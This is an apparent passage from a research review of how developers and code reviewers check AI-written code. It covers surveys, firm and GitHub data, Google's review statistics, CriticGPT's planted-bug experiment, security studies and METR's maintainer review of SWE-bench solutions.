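- The survey's median times for five kinds of AI-assisted work add up to 35.3 hours a week. Medians don't have to add up to a realistic total, but this would leave under five hours of a 40-hour week for meetings, planning and everything else. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, from another software vendor, puts coding at only 16% of developers' time.
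- Digital Applied says that writing code led reviewing by four hours in late 2024. Its own growth rates imply that the lead was less than half an hour in early 2025.
- Every respondent had to be using an AI coding tool to qualify, yet the survey reports that only 64% of in-house developers and 81% of those at agencies had adopted one.

Fuqua's retelling also compares the 11.4 hours with 9.8 hours of "writing new code", but in the original the 9.8 hours cover only writing code with AI.

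Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is a better-documented survey, though Sonar sells tools for verifying code. Of its 1,149 respondents, 59% described the effort of reviewing, testing and correcting AI output as moderate or substantial; 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 27% said it took less. These answers can't be converted into hours. The report's closest figure is the 24% of their week that developers spend on "toil", which also includes managing technical debt and debugging old code. BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* apparently turned this figure into the statement that developer work "remains fixed at 10 hours per week".

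In Sonar's best-known survey result, 48% of developers *completely* agreed that they *always* check AI code before committing it. A press release from Sonar (2026) described this as only 48% of developers verifying AI code, but the other 52% could include people who check nearly every time.

Other vendors' surveys report that checking takes time but measure it loosely. Appfire's *68% spend 4+ hours a week correcting AI’s output* gives its figure for "engineering teams". Four hours would be a tenth of one person's week but a much smaller part of a team's, and the figure includes correcting as well as reviewing. According to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*, a survey by the software company Harness found that 81% of respondents spend more time on code review than before they adopted AI. Organisations in that survey estimated that 31% of developers' time goes into "invisible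 work", but this includes fixing bugs and switching between tools. Perforce, which also sells development software, sponsored a survey of 206 IT leaders in which 52% reported more time spent validating AI output, but the respondents were managers and executives describing other people's work.

Findings from academic surveys are more mixed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second round 82% said they spent less time writing code. On average, respondents reported spending less time on five of six tasks, but not on reviewing. Some said verification was a growing burden, while another recalled doing much more fact-checking six months earlier. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) asked users of coding agents what had made them lose time. Of 67 substantive answers, 18% mentioned verifying output and 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality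 output.

All these comparisons depend on people remembering or imagining how long work takes without AI. The developers in METR's study misjudged this, even though they kept accurate records of individual issues. Survey answers about whether AI has increased or reduced the time spent checking are therefore weaker evidence than recordings or times noted after each task.

Even an accurate measure of review time can be low because people have stopped reading the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and only 56% said they inspect the code changes when reviewing an agent's work. In 2025, three-quarters of METR's developers said they read every line, but they were maintaining projects with unusually high standards, so the two groups aren't directly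 comparable.

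## What happens to code review when teams adopt AI tools?

After a programmer checks AI-written code, a colleague usually reviews it again before it is added to the product. AI tools could lead these reviewers to spend longer on each change because the code needs more correction, or to approve changes with less care because they receive more code than they can read. Team records help distinguish between these effects by showing how much code people submit, how long approval takes and how much reviewers comment.

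Many software workers say reviewers are short of time. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that developers each open at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey, and the answers rely on people's impressions of how their work has changed.

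### Code written and work finished at 655 firms

The largest set of records comes from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton combine Jellyfish's data on coding activity, tasks in the project tracker Jira and calendar events with the dates when firms adopted AI tools. This lets them follow the work from written code to finished tasks.

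Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They use this method because the firms were not randomly assigned to use AI, whereas METR assigned tasks at random in its trial. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and another in November. Between winter and summer, monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 140 at the first firm and from 100 to 110 at the second, which doesn't have agents yet. The second firm's rise of 10 is an estimate of how much the first firm's pull requests would have risen without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is 30 extra pull requests a month. The study combines many comparisons of this kind.

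The method assumes that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small pilots delay software purchases more at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents as part of a wider push to ship more software, since the estimates would then include the effects of the whole push. The estimates also cover everyone at an adopting firm, including engineers who never use the tools, so the effect on a user is probably larger.

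The economists have revised the paper several times. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the main figures from the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study, gives the same sample size. The table compares the estimated effects of adopting coding agents in the August and November versions.

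| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work (resolved Jira issues) | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The newer estimate of the increase in finished work is above 12%, the top of the likely range in the August version. The five additional months of data cover newer agents and give firms longer to adjust to them, but the set of firms also changed, which may explain part of the improvement. For the older coding assistants, neither version finds a significant effect on finished work.

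In both versions, finished work rose much less than code. The November figures imply that each resolved issue now involves about 27% more code than before. To test whether issues had become bigger, Chen and Stratton trained a model for the August version to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each one. They found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed. The additional code may instead come from longer solutions to the same problems, rewriting after review, or work that the firm never released.

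### Waiting time and active review time in firms

Reviews also took longer after firms adopted agents. According to Woodruff, the November version reports that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer to start rose by 59.9%, and the time in "active review" rose by 58.5%. A total can't grow by less than both of its parts, so these figures can't all be averages over the same set of changes, but they show similar proportional increases in both stages.

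Longer waits for review don't by themselves reduce how much a team finishes. If a team submits 100 changes a week and each waits two days instead of one, the team still finishes 100 changes a week, each a day later. Review reduces output if the queue keeps growing, if authors give up on changes, or if reviewing and revising take time that developers would have spent on new work.

There is some evidence that developers' time has moved in this way. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into coding fell by 22.7% and the labour going into review rose by 43.4%. If a developer used to spend six hours a week writing new code and 3.2 hours reviewing, as in earlier studies, they would now spend about 4.6 hours on each. They would still produce more code than before. This is only an illustration, because the starting hours come from other companies and leave out debugging and planning.

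The labour estimate also suggests that "active review" includes more than the time a reviewer spends reading. If firms had 35.7% more pull requests and each took 58.5% more of reviewers' time, review labour would have risen by about 115%, not the estimated 43.4%. Woodruff doesn't define the term, but the active period probably runs from a reviewer's first action to approval, and so includes the hours or days in which the author is making corrections. A 43.4% rise in labour spread over 35.7% more pull requests is an increase of only about 6% in reviewers' effort per pull request. Pull requests also grew by about 6% in length, so the effort per line would have stayed about the same.

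Comments per pull request rose by 38.6%. Pull requests also got longer, but comments per line still rose by about 31%. The August version also reports that reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests for revision. AI review tools may have written some of the additional comments, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams faced with large amounts of AI code approve it without proper review, but took the paper as evidence against this. Woodruff now argues that reviewers are catching poor code and sending it back, and that this explains both the slow reviews and the small rise in finished work. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, which gives this explanation some support.

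Bug reports are a weak measure of escaped defects, however, since they may arrive months after release and the data end in August 2026. The paper has no data on outages, but in one of its 21 interviews, an engineer said AI-generated code had caused some, after which the company required senior staff to approve such code. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay to analyse their engineering teams are probably more disciplined than most.

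Firms may find it hard to add reviewers quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Judging by the Microsoft data, reviewers new to the code would write fewer useful comments. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output is projected to rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps improving at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will get faster approvals by having less of the code read, which would look the same on a dashboard as faster review.

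### From lines of code to releases

Public GitHub data show a similar gap between code written and software delivered. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal usage records to find when each developer first used three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone.

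The researchers compared each adopter with a developer from a year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. They used the earlier period because developers who show no sign of using AI today may be using it privately, which was less likely a year before. But anything else that changed on GitHub during that year can look like an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. They also found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

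For developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, the combined effects were:

| Measure of output | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If only one of these inputs grows, the gain in output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, more code would be useless without more human effort. They estimate a value of 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for effort.

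With that value, and assuming for simplicity that code X and human effort H have equal weight, output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. That is about the limit unless people put in more effort or each hour of effort achieves more.

Code review could account for only part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3, because most of the drop happens before a colleague would normally see the code. The gain shrinks by a factor of about seven between lines of code and pull requests, and by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases. The first drop may reflect agents that write long solutions, along with code that authors rewrite or discard. Only the second could be due to review, and that stage also includes integration, testing and decisions about when to publish.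 Counting releases also understates the increase in delivered software if a project puts more changes into each release.

These gains are much larger than those at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, partly because these figures are for individuals who adopted several tools, while the firm estimates are averages across users and non-users. Public GitHub projects also differ from company software, and many have no second person to review the code.

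Demirer and colleagues also studied new apps and their use in four marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet. Neither explanation involves how quickly programmers review code, so faster review would not necessarily lead to more software that people use.

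### What Google's figures imply per line

Reviewers at Google comment more on AI-written changes than on human-written ones, but the AI changes are also much longer. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools record where code comes from as it is written, so the researchers did not have to guess which parts were AI-generated. Their comparison of reviews covers only changes in the programming language C++. Over the year, the share of C++ changes that were mostly AI-generated rose from 28% to 60%.

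The median AI-generated change was 89 lines long, 2.7 times as long as the median human-written change of 33 lines. The table's second column gives the published ratios, and the third gives those ratios divided by 2.7 as an estimate of the ratio per line.

| Measure | AI relative to human, per change | AI relative to human, per line |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1.39 | 0.52 |
| Blocking threads | 1.92 | 0.71 |
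| Time to merge | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| Build failures | About 1.3 | 0.48 |
| Reverts | About 0.9 | 0.33 |

A blocking thread is a discussion that the author must resolve before submitting the change. A build failure means the automatic process that turns code into a working program failed, and a revert removes a change from the main code.

Tran and colleagues conclude from the per-change ratios that AI-generated code takes significantly more human effort to review. But it received about half as many comments and 29% fewer blocking threads per line. This could mean that the code had fewer problems per line or that reviewers read each line less carefully.

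The per-line figures are rough because they're based on the ratio of median lengths, and a few very long changes could account for much of the code. They also depend on comments increasing in proportion to length, which is doubtful because reviewers in the older Cisco data reported fewer defects per line in larger reviews. If comments increased with the square root of length instead, a change 2.7 times as long would receive 1.64 times as many comments. AI changes would then have 15% fewer comments than expected for their length, but 17% more blocking threads. The review ratios are unadjusted, so they can't show whether Google's reviewers treated AI code more strictly than human code of the same length.

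Comparing the two kinds of feedback with each other partly avoids this problem. Blocking threads rose more than comments did, so there were about 38% more blocking threads per comment. Reviewers of AI changes therefore seem to have raised more problems that had to be fixed, relative to optional suggestions. But AI changes also contained a larger share of new code (a median of 83%, compared with 60%), and reviewers may object more often to new code regardless of who wrote it.

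The lower revert rate is mildly reassuring about serious failures. Tran and colleagues take it as a sign that automatic checks and reviewers catch fatal errors before or during release. But teams revert a change only when someone notices a problem soon and thinks it is bad enough to undo the change. New code may also cause fewer immediate failures because less of the existing system depends on it.

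Less visible problems did get through review. Automatic analysis of submitted code found 1.39 times as many warnings about wasteful copying and memory use in AI-generated code as in human-written code. Over the year, computing use also grew about 5% more, and memory use about 8% more, in functions written mostly by AI than in human-written ones. Warnings about correctness and safety were slightly less common in AI-generated code, at 0.94 times the human rate. A reviewer could have checked carefully that the code worked and still approved wasteful code.

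### Whether review became stricter or thinner

The clearest evidence of less thorough review comes from open-source AI projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose requiring AI developers to explain their work to independent auditors. To find out how much attention people currently pay to such work, they compared pull requests from 224 GitHub organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026.

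By the end of that period, the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand lines was 36% of the early 2024 rate on changes with detectable AI use and 46% of that rate on changes without it. The second group probably includes some AI-written code, because the researchers could find AI use only where it had left a trace.

The median regular contributor also submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024 (an increase of 183%). Multiplying this by the lower comment rates gives 1.0 to 1.3 times the original number of comments. This suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. The estimate is rough because it combines a median for regular contributors with a rate for all reviewed changes.

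Most changes still had a human reviewer. The proportion stayed at about 80% for changes without detectable AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with it. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a small number of prolific accounts.

By contrast, 42 "fleet" accounts used automation to submit at least 300 successful pull requests in a quarter, and people reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, compared with about half in early 2024. The proportion was about 40% among projects that were active throughout, so part of the fall came from a change in which projects had such accounts. Reviewers commented on particular lines in only 3–7% of fleet changes. However, Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume, so some may run older kinds of automation that make routine updates.

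Falling comment rates don't prove that AI tools made reviewers less careful. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents began submitting pull requests. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so the paper attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Those changes could still include AI, since developers in the comparison projects may have used assistants or agents privately.

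Without the comparison group, the study would have appeared to show that agents make reviewers careless. Bodkin and colleagues have no comparison group of projects without AI, so a general decline in commenting could also explain some of their result.

Fewer comments per line may also mean that people now comment on different things. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level matters, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already dealt with small problems. But developers also described code authors who took too little responsibility for AI-written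 code, and reviewers so tired that they skimmed or skipped reviews.

Comment counts are hard to interpret because most review comments have always concerned maintainability rather than functional bugs. If tools now deal with naming and formatting before a person sees the code, the number of human comments could halve without reviewers missing any more bugs, but it could also halve because reviewers are skimming.

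The developers in that survey typically reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week, while Microsoft developers in 2013 estimated an average of 4.7 hours. Some of the increase is probably because Newman and colleagues wrote only to people who had commented on a change in the previous six weeks. About 9% of them gave usable answers, and developers who find review a burden may have been more likely to reply.

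Less thorough review also leaves people knowing less about the code. In the same survey, 50% said code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. In the survey Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study depend on reviewers who already know the code, so a team that approves changes without understanding them may have fewer people able to review later ones.

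The field data suggest that review became stricter in many companies, at least as measured by comments and requests for revision, and thinner in open-source AI projects. Google's figures could fit either pattern, depending on how much comments should increase with length. Companies and open-source projects may differ because companies can move paid staff from writing to reviewing, as Chen and Stratton estimate that firms did, while volunteer projects can't order anyone to review more.

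### AI-written changes from strangers

Open-source projects also receive changes from people their maintainers have never met. Even before AI, these changes took a lot of attention for the amount of code they provided. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. Writing a change took some effort, which discouraged people from sending code they didn't care about. An AI agent removes most of that effort, but the maintainer still has to read the code.

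Maintainers now accept a smaller share of changes from one-time contributors. Afroz and colleagues examined 294 projects and surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and they estimate that this share is 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If maintainers still examine every submission, they have to look at about 22% more submissions for each one they accept. The estimate doesn't show whether the submissions are worse or the maintainers are less patient with strangers.

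Changes that do reach a reviewer also tend to take more discussion. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Tran and colleagues report a larger difference at Google, 24% more rounds, though neither figure allows for the number of lines. Duma and colleagues report that many other AI-generated pull requests get no review. When there is a review, other automated agents often do much of it, and people tend to direct the agent rather than examine the code independently. Averages over reviewed changes make review seem more thorough than it is because they leave out the changes nobody looked at.

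Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries about how they decide which AI-written changes are worth reviewing. Respondents wanted a change of limited size, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. When these were missing, respondents were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change. They did not reject code simply because AI had written it.

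Rahman and colleagues call missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for them. Even a correct change can have a lot of this debt. For example, if a stranger submits a working fix but can't explain why it works, the maintainer has to find out before deciding whether it could break something else. A count of defects found won't include the time this takes, and the contributor may not be around to help when the code needs repair.

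Some signs that maintainers used to rely on have also become less informative. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 77% longer after people began using agents in a project, and interprets this as better documentation. That may be right, but an agent can also write a long, polished description of code its user has never read. Rahman and colleagues' respondents therefore gave more weight to how a newcomer took part in the current review than to their profile or reputation. Answering a reviewer's question is better evidence of understanding than a description, though a contributor can also have an agent answer it.

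Some projects have responded with formal rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required human involvement. Such rules move part of the checking back to contributors, who are supposed to understand and test their code before submitting it, but maintainers can't directly tell whether they did. Restricting submissions would save more time, but it would also turn away newcomers who have checked their work and might have become regular contributors who could share the reviewing.

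## How many defects do reviewers miss in AI-written code?

Team records show how often reviewers comment on AI-written code and how often companies such as Google revert it, but they don't include defects that nobody has noticed. Few researchers have tested people on AI-written code with a known set of defects, and the best-known experiment is from 2024.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, which are unreliable when raters overlook errors. It therefore trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code, and compared it with human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, in which they had paid contractors to hide subtle bugs. In the paper's example, a function is supposed to create several separate empty lists, but the contractor's edit makes it create one list and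 refer to it several times, so a change to one entry changes all of them. Contractors also described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. Raters who knew the planted bug, but not who had written each review, judged whether the review mentioned it.

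Both CriticGPT and the ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots the three detection rates in a bar chart but doesn't state them in its text. When choosing bugs to plant, the contractors looked for ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have favoured people. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs planted in the same way, but ChatGPT did better than the contractors without that training.

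Rushed reading probably doesn't explain the result. Answers in the paper's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 30 to 40 lines of code. If the test answers were about as long, the contractors reviewed fewer than 50 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk's developers found more than half of the defects in their own code while reviewing up to 200 lines an hour.

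McAleese and colleagues looked at some of the human reviews and suggest three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments when they worked without AI help, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The first reason partly restates the shortfall, because someone who notices fewer bugs will also write fewer comments. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider the contractors representative of the experienced people OpenAI was paying for this work.

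People's reviews contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, and ChatGPT's contained the most. In another condition, contractors were given a review drafted by CriticGPT, which they could edit. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The resulting reviews were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but had fewer false alarms, so the contractors helped mostly by removing mistaken comments.

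OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. That figure is how often a rater preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one on code with natural bugs, not the share of bugs found. Raters preferred CriticGPT's unaided reviews to human ones about as often, 63% of the time.

A smaller test in the paper also suggests that people overlook serious errors. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated a "flawless" answer without a critique, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much the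 critiques helped, because the 24% counts only answers in which the model reported a problem.

In the other test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and AI critiques made no significant difference. The researchers had to generate many solutions to find pairs this difficult, so the test doesn't represent ordinary code.

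The main experiment used short answers to single questions, and most of its bugs could be pinpointed to a single place in the code. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer reviewing tool can read the rest of a project and run code. The 2024 comparison is therefore out of date for AI reviewers, but there is no similar reason to think people have become better at finding bugs.

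### Security flaws that programmers submit

Studies of AI-assisted programming provide indirect evidence about review. When a participant submits code from an assistant, any security flaw left in it is one the participant missed.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, five short security-related tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the internet. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers judged fully secure.

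| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant rated its security 3.5 on average, and those without it gave a rating of 2.0. Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to give less secure answers. On the file-access task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

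Some participants checked whether their code worked but not whether it was secure. One received a working but insecure function for signing messages, added a missing import, wrote tests, and submitted the code when they passed. The tests couldn't reveal the flaw because insecure code can still produce a valid signature. By contrast, 87% of the secure answers from the assisted group involved significant edits to the AI's output.

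The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than it looks in the table. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person changes that group's percentages by about seven points. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and corrected for the number of tests, the assistant's effect wasn't statistically significant on any single task. Across all five tasks, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

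Other studies of this kind have had mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. Sandoval and colleagues found that 58 students using Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security among 25 participants only on more complex problems.

Mousavi and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 44 professional Java developers hired through a freelancing site. Each developer did one of two tasks with Copilot and the other without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let an application count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess the security of their code.

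Copilot made the developers faster. On the harder Gmail task, 91% of those using it produced working code, in an average of 23 minutes. Without it, 45% did, in an average of 62 minutes. But none of the code for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could have intercepted the traffic.

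After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Only 3 of 44 disagreed after using Copilot, compared with 8 of 44 after working without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since most developers also failed to recognise flaws in code they had written without AI, trust in Copilot can't fully explain why they missed them. Many probably didn't know what secure code for these tasks required. The figures may understate their doubts, since the researchers counted a neutral answer as a failure to recognise the problem.

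Some of the flaws would have been easy to find. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code for security, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing certificate checks. Only two developers had deliberately mentioned security in their own requests.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) similarly found that in 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that AI-written code took a user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing the request. The other asked the AI if there were other security concerns, and it pointed out one the participant hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

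These studies measure whether people notice flaws while trying to get something to work. A colleague reviewing the finished code might notice more. But many programmers now check an agent's output under much the same conditions as these participants, focusing mainly on whether it works.

### Recent experiments on reviewing AI-written code

Coding agents now submit changes that cover many files, but few experiments measure how many defects people find in such changes. The closest recent experiment with scored answers tested people on much smaller pieces of code.

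In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of whole programs, because there is less to read. Each participant saw ten short functions with one assertion each and decided whether each assertion was correct. Half were wrong. The survey took 45 to 60 minutes, or about five minutes per function.

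One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looks plausible, but it keeps duplicates from the first list, so it raises an error on some correct results. To notice this, a reviewer has to think of a list with a repeated element and work out what the assertion would do with it.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions (a 26% false alarm rate) but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones (the detection rate). They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment, around 4 out of 5, so their confidence gave little indication of which assertions needed another look.

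The usefulness of such checking depends on how many assertions are wrong. At these rates, if 10 out of 100 assertions were wrong, a programmer would accept 5 of the 10 wrong ones and 67 of the 90 correct ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before checking, and 23 of the 28 rejected assertions would be correct. People might behave differently when errors are rarer than in the experiment.

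AI-written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, yet participants who saw these flawed explanations were more confident than those who saw none. In follow-up sessions, ten developers who thought aloud while judging assertions often matched each part of an assertion to the function's written description. Reviewers who do this can miss an error in how the parts work together.

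In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. The AI-use labels did not bias the ratings. Three of the pieces were human-written code from earlier research on code review, with two or four planted bugs each. The fourth was AI-generated and had no planted bugs, so the experiment doesn't measure how many bugs people miss in AI-written code.

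None of these experiments measures how well people review a large agent-written change to a project they know, with test results available and other work waiting. They also don't cover the natural errors of current models. Those errors may be harder to spot than the ones in GPT-4's assertions if models now avoid the more obvious mistakes, but this is an untested guess.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

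METR studied larger pieces of AI-written code and more experienced reviewers in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, AI models write code to fix real issues from open-source projects, and automated tests determine whether each fix passes. METR recruited four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis covers those that passed the tests.

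The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for corrections. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written reference solutions that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke something else in the project or failed to fix the issue. These functional problems are natural defects that the tests missed and a person caught.

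Current maintainers accepted 68% of the reference solutions and turned down about 15, although earlier reviewers had approved them all. This could mean that maintainers are inconsistent, or that today's maintainers share a stricter standard than their predecessors. If every solution had a 68% chance of acceptance by any maintainer, two maintainers would agree on only 56% of them (0.68² + 0.32²). If today's maintainers share a stricter standard, 32% of the solutions fall short of it and two maintainers would agree every time. METR can't separate these explanations because only one current maintainer reviewed each solution. The sample is also small, so the data are consistent with an acceptance rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%.

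The maintainers' other ratings suggest that many of the disagreements were over details. On average, they rated the reference solutions 90% of the way to an acceptable change, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Missing context may also have mattered, since the issues were old and the original authors weren't available to answer questions.

METR adjusts for these rejections by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as they rejected the reference solutions, and it doesn't account for bad changes they accepted. Nobody checked the accepted changes for remaining defects, so the study doesn't measure what share of defects maintainers caught, and it could underestimate how many AI changes were unacceptable.

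The comparison with human code is also uneven, because the reference solutions had been through a real review, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR warns that newer models might do better and that better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The changes were fairly small, with about 17 lines changed in the average reference solution. METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper change themselves. The article doesn't include their answers, which would help show whether checking code takes less time than writing it.

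### Tracing bugs back to merged changes

Researchers can also find escaped defects by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. They usually look for the change that last edited the lines the fix replaced. If that change came from a merged pull request, the bug got past whatever review the pull request received.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses this method to compare merged pull requests from agents and from people, quarter by quarter. The paper reports a decline over time and suggests that reviewers may have learned the strengths and weaknesses of AI-written code, or the agents may have improved. The decline could also occur because developers have had less time to find bugs in recent changes. Comparing agents with people in the same quarter reduces this problem, unless developers find bugs in one kind of code sooner than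 in the other. The tracing method also works poorly for omissions. If a programmer forgot a security check, the fix may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to trace.

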